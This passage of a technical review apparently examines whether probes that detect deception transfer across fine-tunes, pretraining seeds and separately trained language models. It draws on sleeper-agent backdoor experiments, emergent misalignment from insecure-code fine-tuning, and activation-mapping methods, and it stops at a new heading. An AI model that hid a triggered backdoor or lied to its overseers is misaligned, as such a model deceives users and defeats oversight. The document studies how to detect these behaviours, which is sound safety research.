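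The probe was the difference between the model's activations on two short texts. In both, a person asks the model whether it is a helpful AI, and the answer is "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The probe separated prompts that would lead to flawed code from prompts that wouldn't with an AUROC of 0.993, measured at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The same texts and method worked on sleeper agents with other base models, training methods and harmful behaviours.

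The recipe for building the probe replicated well, but Anthropic fitted a new direction on each model it tested. The results therefore don't show whether a probe fitted on one sleeper agent would work unchanged on another, even one with the same base model.

The high scores may also be due more to the sleeper agents than to the probe. The best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 0.953. In the middle layers, the largest source of variation among activations for coding questions was whether the prompt contained the trigger. Almost any sensible method would find such a strong signal, which could explain why the result was so consistent across models. The probe showed no separation on Claude 2 without sleeper-agent training, so the fine-tuning created the signal. Anthropic suggests that the strength of the signal may be an artefact of how it inserted the behaviour, and that naturally arising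 deception might not produce it.

The contrast with Cooney and colleagues' model organisms fits this explanation, although the tasks also differ. Anthropic's probe predicts whether the model will misbehave on a coding question. The detectors in Cooney and colleagues' study must recognise a denial, and no single trigger separates all of the organisms' honest responses from their dishonest ones.

### Do misaligned fine-tunes share one direction?

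If different kinds of harmful training all changed a model in the same way, a detector built on one fine-tune could work on the others. The best evidence on whether they do comes from emergent misalignment, in which narrow training leads to broad misbehaviour. For example, a model fine-tuned on insecure code may recommend crimes when asked about something unrelated. This misalignment includes many kinds of harmful answers, so a misalignment direction isn't necessarily an honesty direction.

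Researchers usually take the direction to be the difference between a fine-tuned model's mean activations on misaligned and aligned responses. If $\hat{v}$ is this direction scaled to length 1, they can test its effect by removing it from every activation:

$$h' = h - (\hat{v} \cdot h)\,\hat{v}$$

In 2025, Soligo and colleagues argued that fine-tunes on different datasets converge on nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Removing one model's direction from another also reduced the second model's misalignment.

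Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that this depends on the form of the training data. Earlier studies mainly used three datasets of bad medical, financial and sports advice, each pairing requests for advice with harmful replies. Li and colleagues added insecure code, and rewrote some of the conversational data as code with the same content, so that a bad medical answer became the output of a function. They also used a dataset of unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos.

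The table gives the average cosine similarity between pairs of fine-tunes of the same model. The last column applies the cosine formula from the rotation example to a hypothetical frozen probe, assuming that the probe points along the first model's direction and that the second model's own probe has an AUROC of 0.95.

| Model | Training data of the two fine-tunes | Cosine similarity | AUROC of frozen probe, by formula |
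|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical, financial | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Financial, insecure code | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical, insecure code | −0.04 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical, aesthetic | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical, medical as code | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical, aesthetic as code | −0.12 | 0.42 |

The probe scores are only illustrative, since Tsatsos's frozen probes often did better than the formula. They show how a probe might work well between two advice fine-tunes of a model but be useless on a code fine-tune of it. Changing the format lowered the similarity even when the content stayed the same.

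Li and colleagues' medical fine-tune of Olmo gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered this to 1.30%, but removing the direction from the insecure-code fine-tune raised it to 15.28%. The two directions are therefore not interchangeable. The increase doesn't prove that they have opposite meanings, because deleting a large component of the activations can disturb a model in many ways.

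Two other studies from 2026 support convergence, but both rely on the advice datasets. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B separately on medical, financial and sports advice. They copied the output of one attention head at a time from each fine-tune into the base model and measured how far this moved the base model's activation towards the misalignment direction. Three of the 368 candidate heads ranked in the top five for all three fine-tunes.

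These heads also influenced behaviour. When Haseeb and Tahir replaced the top five heads' outputs with those of the base model, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 38.9% to 22.9% for the medical model, from 50.7% to 12.5% for the financial model and from 41.7% to 11.1% for the sports model. Replacing random heads in the same layers had much less effect. The test used only nine prompts. All three directions were defined using the medical model's responses, which may have made the fine-tunes look more alike.

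*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a similarity of 0.90 between the directions of independently trained models, compared with 0.11 for a random baseline. Nadaf proposes that fine-tuning uses a structure already present in the original model. To find it, Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B read the same responses after a description of the speaker as either reckless or careful, and recorded how the activations changed. The changes for four unrelated topics, including code, overlapped far more than expected by chance.

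Removing this structure throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. It also removed the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to teach, so it may have prevented the model from learning much of the data. All of Nadaf's measurements come from one model.

The findings conflict less than the titles suggest, because Li and colleagues also found high similarity between fine-tunes on advice, the kind the other studies examined. The evidence therefore supports a direction shared by fine-tunes on similar data, but not one shared across every kind of fine-tuning that causes misalignment. Nadaf's result for code doesn't settle the matter, because a model reading about a reckless programmer may not change in the same way as a model trained on insecure code.

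Li and colleagues found evidence that prompted and trained misbehaviour differ. After fine-tuning on insecure code, models behaved worst on prompts whose activations were close to those of the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.75 between distance and harmfulness. When the team instead instructed the original models to be evil, the average correlation was −0.08. Prompted and trained misbehaviour are therefore poor substitutes for each other here, as prompted and trained lies were for Cooney and colleagues' detectors.

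All of these comparisons change the dataset. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) instead fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the same risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. They looked for a run that learned the advice equally well but was less misaligned elsewhere. They found no meaningful difference between the runs, and the largest gap shrank as they tested more responses, as it would if it were sampling noise.

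This suggests that the training data matter more than the path of training, at least for average misbehaviour. But Zhang and colleagues measured what the models wrote and did not fit detectors, and changing the schedule isn't the same as changing the seed. An average over many questions could also hide differences like those between the BERT models.

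## What changes when pretraining is repeated with a new seed?

Fine-tunes of one base model start from the same weights, but pretraining runs with different seeds share only the architecture, code and training text, so they could differ in almost anything a probe measures. Recipe replication, which fits a new probe on each run, is the natural way to compare them. Frozen transfer, which applies one run's probe unchanged to another, is less promising because *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) suggests that features from different seeds match only after a rotation.

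No study seems to have compared honesty or deception probes across pretraining seeds of a language model trained on ordinary text. The closest evidence comes from truth probes on very small models and from probes for grammar, topic or the state of a board game. In these experiments, a probe's score usually changes little with a new pretraining seed, but the layer that carries the signal and the model's individual answers can change.

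### Truth probes on models trained five times

The closest study is by Ravfogel and colleagues, who trained their small transformers from scratch with five seeds and fitted new truth probes on each model. Besides the artificial sequences, they used CounterFact, a collection of simple facts such as where people work or which languages they speak. Each training example joined two statements that were either both true or both false, and in 99% of examples both were true.

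As with the artificial sequences, the models from every seed memorised the facts first and developed a truth signal later. By the end of training, the last layer separated true from false statements about workplaces almost perfectly. The models differed mainly in how quickly they learned to lower their confidence in a memorised fact after a false statement. With the artificial sequences, models learned to do this at about the same time as the truth signal appeared, so the seed may affect when the signal appears more than whether it does.

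Timing matters because the training loss might not reveal the difference. If a share $\rho$ of the examples is true, a model that knows whether the current example is true can lower its loss on the last word by up to

$$H(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits. This is 1 bit when half of the examples are true, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are. Two runs stopped at the same step could therefore have nearly equal losses even if only one had developed a truth signal. Real text is much messier than these examples, and Ravfogel and colleagues don't expect large models to work in exactly this way.

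### Fifty runs that score alike and answer differently

*PolyPythias* provides the largest public set of repeated pretraining runs, with ten seeds at each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each run covers about 300 billion tokens and has 154 saved checkpoints. The seed changes both the initial weights and how the training code packs documents into batches.

At each size, nearly all of the runs reached similar accuracy on multiple-choice questions. To find out whether they also gave the same answers, the team compared each run with seed 0 using Cohen's kappa. This measure corrects the share of matching answers, $p_o$, for the share $p_e$ expected by chance:

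$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

On two sets of science questions, kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until the end of training. If the answers are spread evenly over four options, chance agreement $p_e$ is 0.25, and a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs agree on about 63% of the questions. The team suspects that all of the models first settled on the same wrong answers, so the early peak probably doesn't reflect shared knowledge.

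This disagreement complicates any comparison of honesty probes, because the same false answer could be a lie from one run and an honest mistake from another. As with the dishonest fine-tunes, using the same labels for every run could then make a stable probe look unstable. The problem may be smaller in stronger models, since models this small guess at many questions and there is little reason for their guesses to match.

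### Linguistic probes on every run

The *PolyPythias* team also carried out recipe replication for seven linguistic tasks, including parts of speech, named entities, sentiment and topic. For each run and checkpoint, they fitted a new probe to a weighted sum of all the layers,

$$h = \sum_l \alpha_l h_l$$

and learned the weights $\alpha_l$ together with the probe. Scores improved from about step 1,000 and mostly levelled off by step 10,000. The pattern hardly depended on size. When the team compared how the scores developed in different sizes of model, the average correlation was 0.99.

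The team concludes that the representations remain similar across seeds. Their measurements support this for the amount of information probes can extract, but are weaker evidence about where that information is, because a weighted sum over all layers can give the same score if the signal moves from one layer to another. The team also measured the angles between probes, which had fallen to about 20 degrees by the end of training. These angles compare successive checkpoints of the same run, so they don't show whether two seeds use similar directions.

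### Two runs that went wrong

Only two of the 50 runs, seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model, were outliers. Their accuracy on at least one task was more than two standard deviations from the average for that model size, and they were the only runs whose training loss suddenly spiked.

The weights of the two outlier runs began to deviate from those of stable runs long before accuracy fell. The team used a statistical model to sort each run's checkpoints into five states, based on measures such as the size and variance of the weights. Stable runs passed through the states in order, while the two outliers entered one state too early, skipped the next and later returned to earlier ones. However, the team needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict a run's final accuracy reliably.

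The published scores are averages and standard deviations over all seeds, so it is unclear how the linguistic probes performed in these two runs. A developer would probably notice such a run from its loss and discard it, so a run with a normal loss but a weak truth signal would be more dangerous for deception detection.

### Which words the runs disagree about

Multiple-choice answers show only the model's top choice. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full predictions of five *PolyPythias* seeds at each size. For two runs that give the next token $s$ the probabilities $p(s)$ and $q(s)$, they calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

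$$\sum_s p(s)\log\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

which is zero if the predictions are identical and grows as they differ. Averaged over 4,662 tokens of text, it went through four phases. The runs stayed about equally similar until step 16, when all of them still gave every token nearly the same probability. They then became much more alike until about step 256, as they learned how common each word is. Between steps 256 and 2,000, they began to use context and moved sharply apart. After that, the larger models slowly became more similar again, but the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started.

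Each model kept improving throughout training, even while the runs were diverging, so a falling loss does not show that two runs are becoming more alike.

The runs agreed most on frequent words and on function words such as "the" and "of". They agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and their predictions for rare tokens were further apart at the end of training than at the start. Factual statements usually depend on names and other content words, so seeds may differ more on truth than on grammar. However, the experiment measured predictions rather than activations. The five seeds also included seed 3, an outlier at 410 million parameters, which may exaggerate the disagreement at that size.

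### The same mechanism in a different layer

Two pretraining runs can correspond in some ways and differ in others. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes five kinds of correspondence. The last column of the table applies each to a truth signal.

| Kind | What matches between runs | For a truth signal |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Some component does the same job | A new probe can separate true from false in both runs |
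| Development | It appears at a similar point in training | The signal appears after similar numbers of steps |
| Position | It is in the same layer or at a similar depth | The same layer gives the best probe |
| Relation | It interacts with other components in the same way | The signal comes from the same kind of earlier component |
| Configuration | It has the same geometry | The two probes have matching directions |

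Recipe replication with a free choice of layer tests only the first kind. If the layer is fixed, it also depends on position.

Trott tested whether a simple mechanism, attention heads that look at the previous token, develops at the same time and in the same layer across seeds. In nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes, these heads appeared at around step 1,000. The growth of this attention over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size. The layer was less predictable. In the six-layer, 14-million-parameter model, the strongest heads were in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others.

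Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, found the same pattern in a task closer to understanding language. They gave models pairs of phrases such as "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb" and measured how far apart the activations for "lamb" were. They checked how well these distances matched human judgments of whether the word meant the same thing in both phrases. In all nine seeds of Pythia-14M, performance changed sharply at similar checkpoints, although the final scores varied. The attention head that attended most to the describing word was in layer 3 in about half the runs and layer 4 in the rest.

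The location also affected what the activations contained. In the original Pythia-14M, layer 3's activations matched human judgments best. Disabling two key heads in that layer lowered performance, measured as a share of the intact model's score, by about 21 percentage points more than disabling other heads there did.

A probe fixed at layer 3 could therefore work in one run and find a weaker signal in another, even if both models eventually carry out the same computation. Moving the probe to a later layer may help because the residual stream carries information forward, but later layers can overwrite that information or make it harder to read. Choosing the best layer separately for each run avoids this problem, but it tests whether some layer carries the signal rather than whether the original procedure still works at a fixed layer.

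The risk may be smaller in large models. Natarajan and colleagues found that the choice of layer between 20 and 31 in Gemma 2 9B had little effect on deception probes. If the signal is readable across that range, a shift of one or two layers should matter little. But a one-layer shift in a six-layer model is a sixth of its depth, which is equivalent to seven layers in Gemma. Nobody knows whether layer shifts between seeds stay at one layer or grow with the model's depth.

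A fixed token position carries the same risk, since the truth signal also moved between tokens in Ravfogel and colleagues' multi-layer models.

### Retraining the model compared with refitting the probe

A spread between pretraining runs includes some noise from fitting the probes. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, measured both. They trained transformers with about 25 million parameters to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, in which players capture pieces by flipping them to their own colour. They then fitted linear probes to read each square of the board from the activations. Probe skill is

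$$1 - \frac{L_{\text{probe}}}{L_{\text{trivial}}}$$

where $L_{\text{probe}}$ is the probe's error rate and $L_{\text{trivial}}$ is the error rate from always guessing each square's most common state. A perfect probe scores 1.

The team trained each model with three different seeds. They also made three simpler versions of the game by changing where players may place pieces, removing the flips, or both.

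| Game | Probe skill, trained model | Probe skill, random weights | Standard deviation of skill over three seeds | Standard deviation of edit index over three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 0.975 | 0.577 | 0.003 | 0.015 |
| Simpler placement, flips | 0.947 | 0.674 | 0.000 | 0.245 |
| Simpler placement, no flips | 0.988 | 0.581 | 0.001 | 0.196 |
| Standard placement, no flips | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.001 |

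In every experiment, including some with moving discs instead of a board, the standard deviation of probe skill across retrained models was at most 0.004. Refitting the linear probe on an unchanged model, using six to ten seeds to vary the probe's starting weights and the held-out data, moved the skill by at most 0.0007. For standard Othello, retraining the model had at least four times as much effect as refitting the probe. But when the game's placement and flips are simpler, the spread between retrained models rounds to zero, so it may be no larger than the variation from refitting the probe.

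Even the larger figure is tiny, but Othello is a favourable case. A model must keep track of the board to predict legal moves well, and the probes had nearly perfect scores. The loss calculation above suggests that tracking truth improves a language model's predictions much less.

The last column shows a difference that does not appear in the probe scores. Brodjian and colleagues used each probe's direction to change the activations as if one piece had flipped, then checked whether the predicted moves fitted the new board. Their edit index runs from −1, if the moves still match the old board, to +1, if they match the new one. With simpler placement and flips, the three models' probe skill agreed to within about 0.0005, but their edit index had a standard deviation of 0.245.

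Most of that spread occurred because the procedure chose a different layer or editing strength for each seed. With these settings fixed, the standard deviation was between 0.05 and 0.07, still well above the 0.016 that refitting the probe could cause. Models with equally accurate probes can therefore respond differently when someone pushes their activations along the probe's direction. Detection doesn't require such edits, but a developer who also uses an honesty probe to steer a model can't rely on the probe's accuracy alone.

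### Probes on a model with random weights

A stable score across seeds means little if the probe would also work on an untrained model. In the last row of the Othello table, which has no flips and uses standard placement, every square always holds the same colour of piece, so a probe can read the board from the list of moves. It scores 1.000 even when the model's weights are random, and retraining with a new seed can't change that score.

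*Probing the Geometry of Truth* applies the same kind of control to truth probes, using Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. It fits the probes at layer 12 on 70% of a set of statements about classes of animals and tests them on the rest.

| Probe | Random weights | Pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Small neural network | 0.52 | 1.00 |
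| Difference of means | 0.58 | 1.00 |

The AUROCs near 0.5 show that these probes weren't detecting truth from the wording alone or creating a signal out of arbitrary features. The initial weights therefore contain no truth signal for a pretraining seed to preserve or destroy, so the seed can only influence how the signal develops.

This control used one easy set of statements. A deception probe trained on contrasting instructions might work even on a model with random weights, because the words "honest" and "dishonest" appear in the prompts and could produce different activations without any training. A seed comparison for such a probe would need its own control.

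### Can small models stand in for large ones?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with fewer than 500 million parameters, and small models may not represent truth well enough for comparing seeds to be useful. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, probes trained on affirmative statements and tested on negated ones did not beat chance on any of six topics for Llama-2-7B, which is 17 times the size of the largest model in *PolyPythias*. They beat chance on four topics for Llama-3.1-8B and on all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

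Probes for other properties also improve with model size. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) reports that probes could tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences on 13.4% of 67 datasets for Pythia-14M and 94.0% for Qwen3-14B. According to *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025), probes that predict whether a model will recall a fact correctly became steadily more accurate from Pythia-70M to Pythia-12B.

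Some signals may be almost absent in models below a certain size. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) describes probes that read which items a prompt has linked together. The probes ended near chance in Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters, but their accuracy was 0.65 to 0.71 in models with 1 billion or more. If honesty depends on keeping track of context in this way, honesty probes could do equally poorly on all ten seeds of Pythia-410M, which would be uninformative about larger models.

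A weak signal hides seed effects in much the same way as a nearly perfect one. Suppose the class separation $d'$ is 10% larger in one run than in another. Using the same AUROC formula as before, $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, the visible difference depends on how strong the signal is:

| Signal | $d'$ in the two runs | AUROC in the two runs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.20 and 0.22 | 0.556 and 0.562 | 0.006 |
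| Moderate | 1.50 and 1.65 | 0.856 and 0.878 | 0.023 |
| Strong | 4.00 and 4.40 | 0.998 and 0.999 | 0.001 |

Small models would therefore be most useful on tasks where their probes score well above chance but leave room for improvement.

The seed effect may differ in size between small and large models. Fehlauer and colleagues' results suggest that larger models become more alike, in which case small models would exaggerate the variation. But the only two outliers in *PolyPythias* occurred at its largest size. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) also reports that benchmark accuracy varied greatly across eight seeds of 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. Much of the variation remained when the data order was fixed and only the initial weights changed, although one benchmark, HellaSwag, was relatively stable. The seed effect may depend more on the property being measured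 and the amount of training than on model size, and nobody has measured it for honesty at any size.

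## Can a probe be carried to an independently trained model?

An unchanged probe should do little better than chance on an independently trained model, because nothing makes the two models use the same axes. If one probe did work on every pretraining run, developers would not have to collect labelled lies for each. A regression between the two models' activations can largely correct the mismatch in axes for probes that recognise correct answers, but no study seems to have tried such a regression with a deception probe and two pretraining seeds.

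### Why an unchanged probe should fail

A transformer's outputs don't depend on the orientation of its residual stream. A typical block reads the stream $x$ through one weight matrix, applies a non-linear function $\sigma$, and writes the result back through another matrix:

$$F(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x)$$

Now pick any rotation $Q$, replace $W_{\text{in}}$ with $W_{\text{in}}Q^\top$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ with $QW_{\text{out}}$, and give the new block the rotated input $Qx$. Since $Q^\top Q$ is the identity, the rotations cancel before $\sigma$, and the block writes

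$$QW_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,Q^\top Q\,x) = Q\,F(x)$$

The stream after the block is $Q(x + F(x))$, a rotated copy of the original. *ARO* (2026) extends the argument to the whole network by rotating every matrix that reads from the stream or writes to it. The model then gives every token the same probability as before, although all its residual-stream activations have changed. *QuaRot* (2024) uses such rotations so that language models can run with 4-bit numbers.

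A probe $w$ from the original model computes $w \cdot Qh$ on the rotated one, which may be unrelated to $w \cdot h$. The right probe for the rotated model is $Qw$, because $(Qw) \cdot (Qh) = w \cdot h$. Refitting on the same examples would give $Qw$, since the rotation also leaves the penalty $\lambda\lVert w \rVert^2$ unchanged. For this pair of models, recipe replication would succeed, with the refitted probes agreeing on every example, but frozen transfer would fail.

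Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) argue in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that plain gradient descent doesn't favour any one orientation of a model's activations. If the initial weights come from a distribution that is the same in every direction, such as independent Gaussians, then training with rotated activations gives the same distribution of outcomes as training without the rotation.

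Two parts of a real transformer complicate this. The first is the normalisation step before each block. A common version, RMSNorm, divides the activation by a measure of its length, which a rotation does not change. LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates, so it treats the direction in which all coordinates are equal differently from the others. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to remove this difference by rewriting a LayerNorm model as an equivalent RMSNorm model.

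The other complication is Adam, a widely used optimiser that scales its steps separately for each coordinate. *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* describes rotating a network's parameters, training it, and then undoing the rotation. Plain stochastic gradient descent gives the same model as training without the rotation, but Adam gives a different one. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) of Anthropic note that individual coordinates are special in practice, and tentatively attribute this to Adam. They also ruled out layer normalisation and numerical rounding as causes.

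Favoured axes wouldn't make a frozen probe transfer to a model trained from a new seed, though. Adam applies the same rule to every coordinate, so even if it pushed the truth signal onto a single axis, a new seed could put the signal on a different one.

Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, tested how independently trained models line up. They trained two small GPT-2-style models from scratch with Adam, then averaged their weights in varying proportions, which works poorly if the models store the same features in different places. The loss rose by up to 4.35 above the level expected from the two originals. They then matched the models' neurons and attention heads and aligned the residual streams as closely as they could. The rise was still 1.58 when they could only reorder the residual stream's coordinates, but fell to 0.41 when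 they allowed any rotation.

The initial rotation also looked largely arbitrary, since its angles were spread almost evenly around the circle. Rotation therefore explains much of the difference between the two models, and more than coordinate swaps do, despite the use of Adam. But a rise of 0.41 remained, so the alignment was incomplete, and the language experiment used only one pair of models. For small image models, the same method removed the rise completely.

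### The arithmetic in 4,096 dimensions

If the orientation is arbitrary, an old probe and the direction it should have in the new model are like two random directions. The squared coordinates of a random unit vector sum to 1, so in $d$ dimensions each averages $1/d$. The cosine between two random directions is therefore typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, that is 1/64, or an angle of about 89 degrees.

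The cosine formula for round clouds then gives the frozen probe's AUROC. If the new model's own probe would score 0.95,

$$\Phi\left(\frac{1.645}{64}\right) \approx 0.51$$

or 0.49 if the cosine is negative. For the frozen probe to reach even 0.80, the cosine would have to be about 0.51, which is 33 times its typical size.

Real activations vary more in some directions than others, so chance can produce AUROCs further from 0.5. Suppose the activations vary along only 20 directions, equally in each. The typical cosine between two random directions in that space is $1/\sqrt{20}$, or 0.22, which gives an AUROC of about 0.64 or 0.36, depending on the cosine's sign. A frozen probe that scores 0.64 on one new seed is therefore weak evidence of a shared direction. Over many pairs of seeds, scores produced by chance should fall on both sides of 0.5.

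### What a similarity score can and cannot tell

Since the axes may differ, researchers often compare models by whether they place the same texts in the same arrangement. Linear centered kernel alignment, or linear CKA, is a popular measure of this. To calculate it, run $n$ texts through both models and put the activations in two matrices, $X$ and $Y$, with one row per text. After subtracting each column's mean,

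$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator equals the sum, over all pairs of texts, of their dot product in one model times their dot product in the other. It is large if texts that are close together in one model are also close together in the other. The score runs from 0 to 1.

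Kornblith and colleagues show that rotations and uniform changes of scale don't affect linear CKA, because neither alters the relative sizes of the dot products between examples' activations. Stretching some directions more than others does change the score. This makes linear CKA reasonable for comparing seeds, but it is weak evidence about any particular probe, because high-variance directions dominate the score.

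A small example makes this plain. Suppose each model has two uncorrelated features. One tracks the topic of the text, with variance 100, and is identical in both models. The other has variance 1, and it tracks truth in the first model but something unrelated in the second. Then

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{100^2}{100^2 + 1^2} \approx 0.9999$$

although the second model has no truth signal at all. A low score can mislead too. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out that two networks can correspond exactly and still have a low raw CKA, for instance because one of them duplicates some features.

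Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested such measures against model behavior. They took BERT models from different pretraining seeds and deleted the principal components of the last layer's activations, starting with those of least variance. They could delete 97% of the components before CKA showed a bigger difference than it did between two seeds. By then, the accuracy of a sentiment probe had dropped from 80% to 63%, where chance is 50%. Two models can therefore be as similar by CKA as two ordinary seeds even if one of them has lost most of what a probe needs.

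Orthogonal Procrustes distance did better. It measures what is left of the difference between two sets of activations after the best possible rotation:

$$\min_{R^\top R = I} \lVert B - RA \rVert_F^2$$

It registered the damage after 85% of the components had gone, when the probe's accuracy was 70%.

Ding and colleagues then tested whether models with a larger distance between them also differ more in behaviour. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the two rankings match perfectly.

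| What varies between the models | Behaviour | CKA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed and layer | Sentiment probe | 0.905 | 0.890 |
| Pretraining seed and deleted components | Sentiment probe | 0.751 | 0.860 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentences with misleading word overlap | 0.462 | 0.551 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonym stress test | 0.227 | 0.243 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numerical stress test | 0.122 | 0.071 |

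The high correlations in the first row come mostly from the choice of layer, which affects probe accuracy far more than the seed does. The third row uses McCoy and colleagues' 100 fine-tunes of BERT, whose accuracy on misleading sentences varied widely. Both measures detected some of that variation using only activations on ordinary sentences. When both seeds varied, the measures detected almost none. Ding and colleagues suggest that the models may have differed too little on those stress tests, or that two sources of variation are harder to disentangle than one.

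Detecting unfamiliar lies is more like the stress tests than like the sentiment probe's task, so a high similarity score between two runs is poor evidence that a deception detector works equally well on both.

### Learning a map between two models

A more direct approach is to learn how one model's activations translate into the other's. Both models process the same unlabelled prompts, and a regression predicts the activations of one from those of the other. If the map from the new model B to the old model A is $h_B P + c$, with activations as rows, then applying the old probe to the translated activation gives

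$$w \cdot (h_B P + c) + b = (wP^\top) \cdot h_B + \text{constant}$$

This is simply a linear probe on B with weights $wP^\top$. It uses no labels from B.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, tried this with pairs of different-sized models from the same family, such as Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M or GPT-2 small and medium. They fitted maps between the two models' activations, in both directions, on ordinary web text. To check a map, they ran the first layers of one model, translated the activations, and finished the computation in the other model. The table gives the resulting next-token loss beside the second model's normal loss.

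| Start | Finish | Loss of finishing model alone | Loss after stitching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | Pythia-160M | 3.14 | 3.99 |
| Pythia-160M | Pythia-70M | 3.60 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium | 2.77 | 3.08 |
| GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 small | 3.07 | 3.35 |

The maps preserve a lot for a single linear step between two separately trained networks, but the losses are well above those of the intact models. Probes transferred better. Averaged over eight classification datasets, a probe trained on Pythia-70M and moved to Pythia-160M was about as accurate as one trained on the larger model. Probes restricted to a few selected features also transferred on most of the datasets, but not on code and language identification.

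Whether a feature transferred seemed to depend on the text used to fit the map. Chen and colleagues also took steering directions that make Gemma 2 2B answer in another language and mapped them to Gemma 2 9B. The transferred German direction produced German 83% of the time, against 85% for the 9B model's own German direction. For Czech, the figures were 0% and 55%. Languages that appear more often in web text tended to transfer better. The Czech direction worked in the 2B model, so the map probably caused the failure.

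### Carrying a correctness direction across 110 pairs

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tested this suspicion in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, using all 110 ordered pairs of 11 instruction-tuned models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. In each pair, they transferred a direction that triggers refusals, a sentiment probe, and a correctness direction from one model to the other. The correctness direction is the closest of the three to an honesty probe.

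The team built the direction from the source model's activations on 50 questions, each with several possible answers. For each question, they subtracted the mean activation for the wrong answers from the activation for the right one, then averaged these differences across questions. The answer selected for a new question is the candidate whose activation projects furthest along the direction. The main test used 400 TruthfulQA questions with four options each.

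The maps were ridge regressions, which add a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the centred activations of the source and target on the same prompts, and let $G = X^\top X$. The solution is

$$W = (G + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

The team measured success as recovery, the share of the target's own improvement that the carried tool reproduces:

$$R = \frac{E_{\text{carried}} - E_0}{E_{\text{native}} - E_0}$$

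For correctness, $E_0$ is the target model's accuracy when it picks the answer to which it assigns the highest probability. For Llama-3.1-8B, this accuracy was 34% on TruthfulQA, and the model's own correctness direction raised it to 78%. A recovery of 77% would therefore mean an accuracy of about 68%, and a recovery of 98% would mean about 77%.

The table shows average recovery in percent for different maps and controls. ARC is a set of science exam questions. The last column gives the sentiment probe's accuracy. The targets' own sentiment probes reached 89.5%.

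| What the map learned from | Refusal | ARC | TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 54 | 16 | 77 | 81.7 |
| The same, plus unlabelled task prompts | 102 | 88 | 98 | 89.6 |
| The same, plus similar prompts from other datasets | 88 | 73 | 82 | 88.6 |
| Grade-school maths questions only | 2 | −66 | 15 | 57.5 |
| Control: random source direction, ordinary questions | 0 | −149 | −3 | 47.5 |
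| Control: random direction in the target | 1 | −150 | −6 | 52.2 |

The task prompts for TruthfulQA and ARC were candidate answers to 200 questions from each dataset, with no indication of which were correct. Adding them raised recovery on TruthfulQA from 77% to 98%, and even ten questions per dataset raised it to 90%. The earlier sleeper-agent experiment showed that a random direction can sometimes do well, but here a random direction sent through the map didn't help at all, so the map alone doesn't explain the result.

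The ARC results show that the ordinary questions lacked candidate answers. The correctness direction is applied to a question followed by a candidate answer, and the map had not been fitted on text of that form, even though the ordinary questions included 600 from ARC.

The experiment also gives a real example of poor transfer despite high CKA. In a slightly larger set of models, linear CKA averaged 0.84 in the middle layers, compared with 0.01 when the team shuffled the prompts. Yet recovery on ARC ranged from −66% to 88% depending only on which prompts the team used to fit the map.

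### The coverage score

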